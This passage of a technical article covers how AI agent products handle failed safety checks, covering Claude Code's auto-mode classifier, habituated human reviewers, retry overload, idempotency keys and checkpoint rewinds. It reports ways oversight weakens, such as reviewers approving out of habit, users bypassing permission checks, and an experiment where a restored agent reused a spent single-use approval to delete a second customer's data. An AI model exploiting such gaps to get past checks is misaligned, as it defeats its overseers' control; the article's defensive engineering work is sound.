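| Allow | $0.04 | $100.00 |
| Block | $19.98 | $19.98 |
| Ask a careful reviewer, who catches 90% of harmful actions | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who approves out of habit and catches 13.6% | $2.03 | $88.40 |
| Postpone | $5.09 | $22.08 |

The product should allow the reversible action. For the irreversible one, asking a careful reviewer is the cheapest option. If nobody is available, blocking costs slightly less than postponing, because the restored classifier would still miss 17% of harmful actions. With these inputs, allowing an action costs less than blocking it until the possible harm reaches about $20,000.

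The catch rate of 13.6% comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which also suggests that people approve out of habit. They reject 39% of its plans, so they do seem to use judgment when a question is worth reading. If a product asks about every failed check, its reviewers will soon perform like the one in the fourth row of the table.

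A person may also not answer at all, so Anthropic has put a time limit on one kind of question. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so the agent isn't left waiting. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

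When a product postpones an action, the situation may change before the action runs. A command that was harmless at noon might delete newer files at three o'clock, so the product should have the check review the action as it would run at the later time. Claude Code applies the same principle over shorter periods. If a developer's own code alters an action after Anthropic's servers have reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the action because the verdict doesn't cover what would now run.

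### How often a dependable check interrupts a task

Suppose a check gives a verdict 99.9% of the time, its failures are independent, and the product doesn't retry. A task that needs 200 checks then gets a verdict every time with probability

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819.

About 82% of tasks finish without an interruption. If each action has to pass three such checks, a task has 600 chances to be interrupted, and only 55% of tasks finish without an interruption.

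A single retry would almost eliminate the problem if failures were independent. Two failures in a row would happen once in a million checks, and 99.98% of the 200-check tasks would finish uninterrupted. But real failures tend to cluster. An availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If that downtime came all at once, only 0.24% of hour-long tasks would overlap with it, but those tasks would fail every check until the outage ended, however many times they retried in the first few seconds. A team therefore needs to measure how long failures last as well as how often they start, because retries suit brief failures and longer ones need one of the four responses above.

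tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) argues that teams should subtract a guardrail's downtime from the availability they promise to customers. If an agent's main model and a guardrail that fails closed are each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the product is available about 99.8% of the time. The same article describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as one that somebody often makes by accident. A developer sets a timeout, and whatever the code does after the timeout becomes the policy.

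### The arguments for and against failing closed

The expected-cost example assumed that the check fails for reasons unrelated to the action. That assumption would be wrong if an attacker could make the check fail, and a product that fails open would then let the attacker's action through. Users also complain within minutes when a product blocks their work, but a check that approves everything can go unnoticed for months. The coding agent with the faulty policy check shows that one component failing open can also disable others that fail closed. Weng and colleagues recommend failing closed on every path through the code.

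Blocking an action is not always safe, though. Refusing a steering command doesn't stop a moving car, and the half-finished database move mentioned earlier is a similar case for software agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tests a guardrail for a simulated driving agent that hands control to a fallback policy when its monitor predicts a failure. The researchers trained the monitor and the fallback together so that the guardrail steps in while there is still time to correct the agent's mistake.

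Blocking too much can also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and that engineers at the payroll company Gusto were moving towards bypassing checks before the company adopted auto mode. This evidence is indirect, because these people were tired of permission prompts rather than failed checks. But a classifier that blocked all shell commands for an hour would give them a similar reason to switch it off.

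*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that a language model controls, addresses both sides of the argument. It rejects ordinary actions if the policy checker crashes or the robot's information is out of date, though the paper acknowledges that this reduces availability. A separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance, each under its own narrow conditions, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. The paper also says the robot's controller must never run the model's raw command just because the authorisation software has crashed.

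An agent product can make the same division. It can fail closed for actions that destroy data, spend money or send information outside the company, and keep a short list of recovery actions, such as saving work and notifying a person, that don't depend on the failed check. Failing open is reasonable for actions whose harm is small and easy to undo. A team can enlarge that group through what Anthropic calls containment, which uses sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls to limit what the agent can reach. If an agent works on a disposable copy of the code with no network access, a wrongly allowed command can do little damage.

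Before relying on a safeguard, developers should check what happens by default when it gives no verdict. Developers who build on Claude Code can register their own code to review an action. According to Anthropic's release notes, if that code fails, the action still runs unless the developer uses a setting added in November 2026 to block it.

### What Claude Code's auto mode does

Interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, now start in auto mode by default. File reads and edits inside the project folder mostly skip the classifier, so an agent can continue with them during an outage. The classifier mainly reviews shell commands and network operations. Anthropic's servers can do this review as part of the agent's normal model requests, or Claude Code can send separate requests to a classifier model.

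| Event | What happens in an interactive session | Who can recover, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks 3 times in a row, or 20 times in total | Auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about actions | The user approves the action, which resumes auto mode. An administrator can list trusted services to prevent more false blocks. |
| The classifier is unavailable | Claude Code denies the action | The agent usually retries by itself, or the user returns to the action later. If the company's cloud account can't use the classifier model, an administrator has to arrange access. |
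| The conversation is too long to check | Claude Code tries to compact it. If that fails, it asks the user or denies the action, depending on which form of review is in use. | The user compacts the conversation, or approves the action if a prompt appears |
| A separate filter refuses the classifier's request | Claude Code denies the action and tells the agent to continue with other tasks | The user switches to approving actions by hand, or starts a conversation without the text that triggered the filter |
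| Ten responses in a row bring no verdict from the server | Claude Code ends the turn | The user sends another message, which restarts the count. If the stop recurs behind a company gateway, the gateway's operator can check whether it is cutting responses short. |

Users and administrators can't change the limits of 3 blocks in a row and 20 in total. The total accumulates over the whole session and resets only when it triggers a pause. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts, so a run of three wrong blocks almost certainly has a common cause. Anthropic says the classifier is usually missing context about the company's infrastructure. Twenty false blocks would take 5,000 harmless checks on average, which only a very long session would reach.

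A single block does little damage, because the agent receives a reason and can try something else. If every false block ended the task, 55% of tasks with 200 checks would end that way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a denial, but it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

Users can override many unsafe verdicts by naming the exact action they want. A general request isn't enough, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise rewriting its history. Some rules apply in auto mode whatever the user says, including one against sending sensitive data outside the company.

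The screen shows whether the safeguard judged an action unsafe or gave no verdict. After an unsafe verdict, Anthropic displays a denial with the name of the rule, such as "Production Deploy", and adds the action to a list from which the user can allow a retry. After a failed or refused check, the user sees a dim "Not run" label or a message about the classifier, and the action isn't added to the list. The main view showed nothing when a subagent's call was blocked until Anthropic added a notice in November 2026.

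When Claude Code counted refused checks together with real blocks, three refused checks in a row would have paused auto mode and let the user approve the action. Separating them made the count more accurate, but refused checks no longer count towards the pause, so the user has to notice the label and change modes without being prompted. A product that gives an event its own category should also give it its own recovery step. A prompt after the second refused check would be enough.

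Before version 2.1.216, an expired login made every classifier request fail, so Claude Code denied every action that needed review until something refreshed the login. It now refreshes the login and retries once. Similarly, when a conversation is too long for the server's check, sending another message brings the same denial until somebody shortens the conversation. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code can compact it automatically on a direct connection to Anthropic.

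### When nobody is there to ask

A developer can run Claude Code from a script or a schedule, with no screen to show a permission prompt. If auto mode pauses during such a run, nothing can answer the permission request unless the developer has connected a tool to do so.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that Claude Code ended such a run after 3 consecutive or 20 total blocks. The current version blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. It does the same when a conversation is too long to check or a filter refuses the classifier's request. A background subagent may receive an error that begins "Agent aborted", which is easy to misread in a log because the run as a whole continues.

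Claude Code ends the run only after ten responses in a row without a server verdict, and then reports an execution error. This rule has changed in the opposite direction, because before version 2.1.280 Claude Code denied each unreviewed action and never stopped. The combination makes sense because an agent that has had several actions blocked may still have useful work to do, whereas ten missing verdicts in a row suggest that the check is down and that every action needing review will fail.

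If an agent continues after a block, its run can end normally without completing the most important step. For example, a nightly job might collect sales figures, write a summary and upload it to a company website. If the upload gets no approval, the agent can still finish the summary and exit, and nobody learns of the problem until a reader finds yesterday's page. After a refused check, the agent may also use up the rest of its budget on actions that can't get a verdict.

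The job's owner can prevent much of this before the run starts.

- Approve the necessary actions in advance with narrow rules, such as permission to run one named upload script.
- Choose the permission mode explicitly. Since version 2.1.302, a scripted run with no mode set starts in manual mode, where Claude Code denies anything that needs an approval it can't get.
- Test for the result, such as a new file on the website, instead of relying on the run to report an error.
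- Send the list of denied actions and their causes to somebody who can act on them.

A connected permission tool can also forward questions to a person's phone or to another program. It needs a time limit, or the run will wait until it gets a reply. Users who leave an interactive session unattended can avoid this wait with a setting, introduced in November 2026, that denies any action that would otherwise wait for an answer to a permission prompt and lets the agent continue.

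### A spending gateway that can't read its records

The choice between failing open and failing closed also arises for safeguards that don't involve a model. For example, the company gateway described earlier blocks requests when it can't read its spending records. The user then sees "spend limit unavailable" instead of "spend limit reached", and asking for a higher cap wouldn't help. Anthropic says this error usually clears on its own, and that users should tell the gateway's operator if it persists.

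Failing closed is harder to justify here than for a command that deletes data, because wrongly allowing a request only loses money, and the company can limit the loss. Suppose 200 developers use the gateway and the records are unavailable for an hour. If each developer loses 15 minutes of work at $60 an hour, blocking costs $3,000. If the gateway instead let each developer spend up to $5 during the outage, the company would overspend by at most $1,000.

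The allowance would need a counter that works without the missing records, such as one in the gateway's own memory. Without a counter, hundreds of agents could keep spending throughout the outage, and blocking them might well cost less. The gateway would also need a separate copy of the list of users with a $0 cap, because the operator has already decided that they should spend nothing.

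## Preventing retries from overloading shared safeguards

A company's spending gateway serves all its developers, and most other safeguards are shared too. Thousands of sessions may send checks to one classifier service, call one model and wait for the same few human reviewers. A retry improves one session's chances by taking more of the shared service's time, which is why Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes retries as "selfish". The extra load is small when failures are rare, but if the service is failing because it is overloaded, each retry makes the problem worse.

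### How an overload outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the theory of metastable failures. The earlier case of a shared classifier kept slow by retries is an example. In a stable state, a system has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In a vulnerable state, it handles its normal load but may not recover from an overload. A trigger, such as a burst of requests, can then push it into the metastable state, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it there.

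Companies often choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Caching classifier verdicts carries the same risk.

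A system can get stuck even when its normal load is well below its capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. With a queue that could hold 150 requests, the server was still stuck when the run ended 30 minutes later, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

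Waiting time explains the difference. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, its client has timed out and sent another copy. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before any client times out.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. Such failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55% of them, for example by dropping requests. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. The reports were often incomplete, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports on severe outages, so the survey can't show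 how common these failures are.

About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change, and about 35% were load spikes. Preventing every trigger is unrealistic, and many different triggers can lead to the same failure, so Bronson and colleagues (quoted in Brooker, 2021) treat the feedback loop as the root cause.

### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers have since tried to make the theory precise enough to find these failures in advance. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) compare two copies of a system that receive the same input, one starting empty and the other just after a surge. The state after the surge is weakly metastable if some continuing input would make the two copies' outputs differ forever. It is strongly metastable if, whatever input arrives first, some later input could still make them differ forever.

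In their example, a server answers three requests per round, and requests start to time out when more than four are waiting. After a burst of ten requests, timeouts trigger retries that add three copies per round, so the queue never empties, even if nobody sends a new request. An operator can end a weakly metastable failure by pausing new work for long enough. To end a strongly metastable one, the operator has to discard the copies or switch off retries. The researchers also prove that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, although many feedback loops are harmless.

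In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) define metastability by how unlikely a system is to escape from a state within a given time. A metastable system may therefore recover by itself, but too slowly to be useful. They criticise a different definition for confusing metastable systems with unstable ones, which receive more work than they can handle. In their simulation, a server that could handle 10 requests a second and received 9.5 still had a full queue ten minutes after a spike. Cutting the load to 8 requests a second brought a quick recovery.

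Isaacs and colleagues define a metastable failure as a self-sustaining collapse from congestion. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition describes a symptom, and that the cause is components that each correct themselves when alone but disturb one another when combined, much like the two sound safeguards in the freeze example. Whether this fault leads to a failure depends on the order in which the system does things.

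Their evidence includes an incident at a large gaming platform. A cluster manager put unresponsive servers to sleep and woke idle ones to replace them. Sleep took effect immediately but waking took longer, so the remaining servers became overloaded, missed their check-ins and were put to sleep too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. Overload was part of this loop, which weakens the case as a counterexample, but an engineer who watched only for long queues could have missed the loop. A health check that removes slow classifier servers faster than replacements can start could cause the same problem.

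### How nested retries multiply

Retries can multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. In Amazon's example, a request passes through five layers, and each makes three attempts. If the deepest call keeps failing, one request causes 3⁵ = 243 attempts at that call. In an agent product, the layers might be a scheduler that reruns failed jobs, the agent's software, a model framework, a company gateway and the service that calls the classifier.

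The full 243 calls occur only if every one fails. Each layer stops at its first success, so together the five behave like a single loop of up to 243 attempts. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of calls is

(1 − *p*²⁴³) / (1 − *p*).

This gives 1.1 calls when 10% fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90% fail and 91 when 99% fail. The load rises sharply only when the service is close to a complete outage, so a test with occasional failures would show almost none of the increase.

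Full queues also limit how much retries increase load. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services that each retried up to three times. With 60% of requests failing at three of the services, their formula allowed for up to 10.3 times the normal load. The simulation measured only 1.34 times, mainly because full queues rejected the excess. Retries still took queue places from new requests, and the success rate was 41.5%, compared with 55.4% without retries.

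Mehan and Saluja also examined 113 retry configurations in 23 popular Python projects. About 31% retried with no delay, and only one configuration randomised its delay. None of the projects coordinated retries between services.

Developers can easily add a layer of retries without noticing. In *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, Klymenko (2026) tested two frameworks that Java programs use to call language models. By default, Spring AI makes up to four attempts, and LangChain4j makes up to three when it isn't streaming the reply. Wrapping either in a general retry library creates a second retry loop, and a gateway can add a third. If the library and gateway each allow three attempts, one Spring AI call could become 36 requests. LangChain4j also retried after about half a second when the provider had asked it to wait three seconds. Its monitoring interface showed one request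 when the provider had received three.

For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at only one point in the stack. In an agent product, the agent's own software is often a good place to retry because it has access to the task's deadline. But each retry from there repeats any work the lower layers had already completed.

### What cancelled retries leave behind

Cancelling a request when its client gives up might prevent this overload, because the server stops working on a request nobody is waiting for. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* on vLLM, open-source software that runs language models, using one H100 GPU and three small open models.

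They measured how many calls the engine could handle, then sent 60% of that number. They raised the load to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, waiting at most three seconds before each retry. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, show the effect of retries and cancellation.

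| Retries | Cancellation | Share of calls made after the surge that got a full answer | Recovery after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 8 to 9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| On | Off | 0% | None within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | None within 12 minutes |

With retries on and cancellation off, each call led to four attempts, so a load of 0.6 times capacity became 2.4 times capacity. The surge also left 182 seconds of work in the queue, more than the 120-second timeout. A smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity left only about 54 seconds of work, and all three models recovered from it despite retries.

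Cancellation removed the abandoned attempt, but the client then sent a new one, which joined the back of the queue. Since the queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, each new one reached the front just as it timed out. The retries that the engine did start typically had less than half a second left. In detailed traces of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 79–85% of the prompt tokens the engine processed belonged to attempts it later aborted.

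Monitoring missed much of this waste because vLLM's counter records a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. The counter left out between a third and a half of the prompt work in those traces, so a system that adds servers based on it would underestimate the load.

The experiment used artificial prompts, one GPU and one version of vLLM, so the percentages won't transfer directly to a large provider. The timeout also determines how large a surge it takes to start the loop. With a ten-minute timeout, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes.

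### When the shared safeguard is a team of reviewers

Human reviewers can be overloaded in the same way. Suppose a team can handle 600 approval requests an hour and normally receives 300. If agents send 900 in one hour, the team ends that hour with a backlog of 300. When the rate returns to normal, the team can handle 300 more requests an hour than it receives, so it clears the backlog in an hour.

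Now suppose that after the surge, agents re-send every waiting request six times an hour, and reviewers have to handle each copy. The 300 waiting requests produce 1,800 copies an hour. With 300 new requests also arriving each hour, the team receives 2,100 an hour but can handle only 600. The reviewers answer the original 300 fairly soon, but by then newer requests are waiting behind the copies and being re-sent too.

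If a request waits *D* hours, agents send about 6*D* copies of it, so the team receives about

300 × (1 + 6*D*)

items an hour. This exceeds 600 once the wait passes ten minutes. At the end of the surge the wait is already half an hour, so the backlog never clears. If each request has an identifier and a re-send only updates the existing entry, the team is back to clearing the backlog in an hour.

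A surge also affects the quality of review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as an agent's safeguard sends them more requests and finds that safety is highest when the safeguard refers fewer actions than it could. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, notes that even before the queue becomes unstable, review stops being useful if the expected wait is longer than the time in which somebody can still reverse the action. The rules for what needs approval therefore have to match the number of reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. Above the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

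A sudden rise in confirmation requests delayed responses to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests created a backlog, so some responses came late and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze in the middle of rides.

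Waymo paused the service, told the cars to park and returned them to depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

Waymo doesn't mention repeated requests, so from its account this looks like an ordinary overload, not a metastable failure. The requests rose together because they had a common cause. Agents' approval requests can also rise together if a new version of a popular tool starts triggering an approval rule everywhere, so a company that staffs its review team for average demand may not have enough reviewers.

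### How each remedy can prolong an outage

Five common remedies reduce the load from retries, but each can also delay recovery.

| Remedy | What it does | How it can prolong an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff with random delay | Lengthens the pause after each failure and varies it between clients | Clients may keep the service overloaded at the maximum pause, or stay idle after it recovers |
| Retry budget | Limits retries to a small share of normal requests | Refuses some retries that would have succeeded |
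| Circuit breaker | Stops all calls when too many fail | Blocks calls that would have worked, and clients may all return at once |
| Load shedding | Rejects work that the service can't finish in time | Rejected clients may immediately try again |
| Merging duplicates | Lets a retry join work already in progress for the same request | A retry can join work that is itself stuck |

Backoff spreads retries out but doesn't limit their number. If 6,000 waiting agents each retry once a minute, they send 100 requests a second indefinitely, and a classifier that can handle only 80 will not recover. A longer maximum pause reduces the load but leaves more agents idle after the service returns. Amazon's usual solution is to limit the number of retries as well. Random delay is still worthwhile because it stops agents that failed together from retrying at the same time.

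A retry budget directly limits the total number of retries. In the standard mode that AWS's *Retry behavior* describes, each retry uses tokens from a shared allowance and each success restores some. A long outage can empty the allowance, so a client may briefly be unable to retry an ordinary dropped connection afterwards. Zhang and Wang tested a budget that limited retries to 10% of first attempts. It restored service on all three models, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only about half of the calls made during the surge got an answer, roughly the same as with no control.

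Merging duplicates delivered all of those calls, though between a third and a half took longer than 120 seconds. Merging failed when the system also cancelled abandoned work immediately, because retries then had nothing to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed this. When the system checked the budget before looking for duplicates, it refused more than 1,100 retries per run, over half of which could have joined existing work with almost no extra work. Merging also requires every retry to carry the same identifier, which the OpenAI Python library did not add by default in Zhang and Wang's test.

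Circuit breakers are riskier for safeguards than for most services. If a classifier fails on half its checks, a breaker that opens at a 50% failure rate stops the other half too, and a product that fails closed then blocks every action that needs a check. In one of Mehan and Saluja's scenarios, the success rate was 63.7% with a breaker, 55.1% with ordinary retries and 65.4% with no retries. But Amazon prefers retry budgets because it found that breakers are difficult to test and can add significantly to recovery time. A team using a breaker should let a few trial calls through at random times so that clients return gradually.

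Load shedding works best when the queue can clear well before calls time out. Zhang and Wang found that a limit of 338 calls, which the engine could clear in about 120 seconds, restored service in only half the runs. A limit of 100 restored service quickly but delivered only 41% of the calls from the surge, compared with 52% with no control. Holding the queue outside the engine and serving the newest calls first delivered 93%, because those clients still had time to wait. This order suits a classifier with short timeouts, but with human reviewers it could leave an old request unanswered for days.

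When an overloaded service drops a safety check, the product must handle the action as it would after any other failed check. Sending the check to a backup provider can spread the outage. *ContinuityBench* (2026) warns that a retry loop that works well with a large main provider can overwhelm a backup with strict rate limits. One retry budget should therefore cover both providers.

A sensible starting point for a shared classifier is to retry in only one layer and merge duplicates before applying the retry budget, so that only retries that can't join existing work count against it. A queue limit gives further protection if merging fails. Zhang and Wang didn't test a queue limit together with merging, so a team that combines them should run its own overload test, with a surge that queues more work than the service can finish before clients time out.

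## Recovering actions and restoring access after a failure

A retry can do harm even when the service has spare capacity, because the first attempt may have worked. Suppose an agent tries to pay a supplier's $500 invoice and the request times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the bank never received the request, is still processing it, or made the payment but failed to deliver the reply.

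### Four responses to an unknown outcome

The simplest response is to send the request again. This is harmless when the request only reads data, but here it would pay the supplier twice if the first request went through.

An idempotency key makes it safe to retry a payment. The product sends a unique key with the payment and the same key with every retry. The bank stores each key with its result, and when it receives a key again, it returns the stored result without paying again. This fails if the bank doesn't support keys, has already deleted the old one, or receives a different key on the retry.

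*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. An immediate retry usually gets the same key, but a retry that falls in the next window gets a new one. Two identical payments that the user intends could also share a key, and the bank would then ignore the second. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems.

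The product can also ask the bank whether the payment exists before retrying. This check needs three possible answers: done, not done and unknown. If the answer is unknown, the product should wait and check again. The check can mislead if the bank's records lag, because a payment made a second ago may not appear yet. Checking only that a record exists can also miss errors. An invoice record may be missing its amount, for example, so Mansoor and colleagues also check the required fields.

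The fourth response is a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier action, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the Saga pattern, a database technique from 1987. The SagaLLM system writes the compensating actions while it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if a step fails.

Compensating for an action is risky while its outcome is unknown, because a refund might return money that nobody paid. The refund can time out too, so it needs its own idempotency key. Some effects can't be reversed. As *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out, restoring a file doesn't undo the disclosure of its contents. The paper proposes that tools declare how to reverse an action, who may do so, what that costs and how long the option lasts.

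A product should therefore use an idempotency key wherever the service accepts one, and where it doesn't, check whether the first attempt worked before retrying. It should compensate only after confirming that the unwanted action took place.

### Testing a check before each retry

Mansoor and colleagues tested checks and keys together in a simulation with two tasks. The agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message in the first task, and record an invoice in the second. The simulator injected four kinds of fault: timeouts after the request had gone out, updates that took time to appear, actions that only partly succeeded, and conflicts with another program's changes. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

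| Fault level | Timeout | Delayed update | Partial success | Conflict | Customer runs with a duplicate: blind retry / with checks | Invoice runs with a duplicate: blind retry / with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 20% / 0% | 32% / 0% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 44% / 16% | 52% / 16% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 72% / 20% | 76% / 20% |

Checking reduced duplicates at every fault level, and four of the six reductions were statistically significant. It also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100% at the high fault level. But a fifth of those successful runs contained a duplicate. The success score evidently doesn't penalise every duplicate, so a team should count duplicates separately.

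The comparison is somewhat biased towards checking, because the blind-retry agent was instructed not to check or use keys. A separate test on the customer task added a third version, which checked but never retried. It succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for blind retries. Its duplicate rate was 20%, compared with 28% and 42%. The gap between the two checking versions may be due to chance, but a retry does give the simulator another opportunity to inject a fault. For a payment or a message, stopping and reporting that the action is unconfirmed may be better than retrying it.

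The published procedure also has a gap that developers shouldn't copy into a product. After its last permitted retry, it returns a failure without checking whether that retry worked. A user who sees the failure may then make the payment by hand, paying twice if the retry had worked.

The experiment used one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and checks written by hand for two simple tasks. Real services will have failures that these checks don't cover.

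### When a crash interrupts an action

A crash creates the same uncertainty as a timeout. When an agent restarts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state), it resumes from the last step the product saved, which may not be the last step it took.

Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, tested crash recovery in a simulated project that trains a model to fold shirts. They crashed the software at 24 points in each of ten versions of the project, restarting it each time. All 240 runs recovered the expected result, including the final decision, the saved models and the computing time charged. But only 210 followed the same steps as a run without a crash. In the other 30, the crash came after a call to the planner but before the software saved the outcome, so the restarted software called the planner again.

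The repeat did no damage because the planner was a fixed table of rules and gave the same answer. A test that compares only final results would have passed all 240 runs. A language model might give a different answer the second time, and a repeated payment would cost money. Ma and Wu say their results don't guarantee that an external action happens exactly once.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that changing the order of steps doesn't solve the problem. If the product records the payment before making it, a crash between the two steps leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid. If it pays first, a crash before it records the payment leaves a paid invoice that still looks unpaid. The paper recommends transactions, idempotency guarantees or durable records of external effects.

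A durable record can consist of two entries. Before paying invoice 1042, the product records the planned payment and the key it will use. After the bank replies, it adds the result. If the product restarts and finds a planned payment with no result, the outcome is uncertain, and the record shows which key to reuse.

The software should create that key, because a restored model may invent a new one. In an experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent generated a reference for a bank transfer, made the transfer and then crashed. After the software restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent generated a different reference, so the bank treated the second request as a new payment. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers deliberately put the checkpoint just before the transfer, so the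 experiment shows how the failure happens but not how often.

A survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of problems with tool side effects in all of them, such as repeated charges and emails sent twice. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Restoring an agent can also give it back an approval it has already used. In the same experiments, an agent deleted one customer's data with a single-use approval. After a restore, it still held the approval but didn't remember using it, and could delete another customer's data. Both attempts worked when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

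### What a rewind can restore

These failures happen because a checkpoint covers only what the product controls. Google's agent toolkit, for example, can rewind a session, but according to *ChronoMem* (2026), rewinding doesn't restore data shared across the user's sessions or the state of external services. If an agent emails a customer and the user then rewinds the session, the customer still has the email, but the agent no longer has a record of sending it.

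Many systems offer no rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *AgentRewind*, that can restore an agent's context and workspace files together. It saves both each time the model makes a decision. An agent that judges itself stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. The system then reverts changed files, brings back deleted ones, removes new ones, and adds the note to the restored context. It copies the earlier steps from a log without running them again, so their external effects don't recur.

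Restoring a checkpoint can't undo network requests, calls to external services, or anything else outside the workspace files. The agent may repeat external actions it took after the checkpoint unless the note mentions them.

One of Zhuang and colleagues' examples shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some test files, six of them deliberately broken, without changing them. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. An agent that carried on from there couldn't recreate the originals. One that started again got them back but lost its repairs, and 26 restarts all failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

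The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The results are for GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and context, and keep a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind files and keep a note, but not rewind context | 65.9% |
| Rewind files and context, but keep no note | 51.2% |
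| Rewind context and keep a note, but not rewind files | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's context without its files was worse than not rewinding, probably because the restored context described files that had since changed. Rewinding without a note was also worse than not rewinding, which supports the earlier suggestion to restart from a clean checkpoint with a short account of what failed.

AgentRewind also helped agents leave stuck states. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended after failing the same requirement five times in a row, and resumed each one both with and without the ability to rewind. With rewinding, 30% of the runs recovered, compared with 8% without it.

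The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and its tasks involve many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which suits a rewind system. The gain was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Returning to an earlier state often isn't enough, as the other 70% of the stuck runs show.

### Crash-only software and recovery-oriented computing

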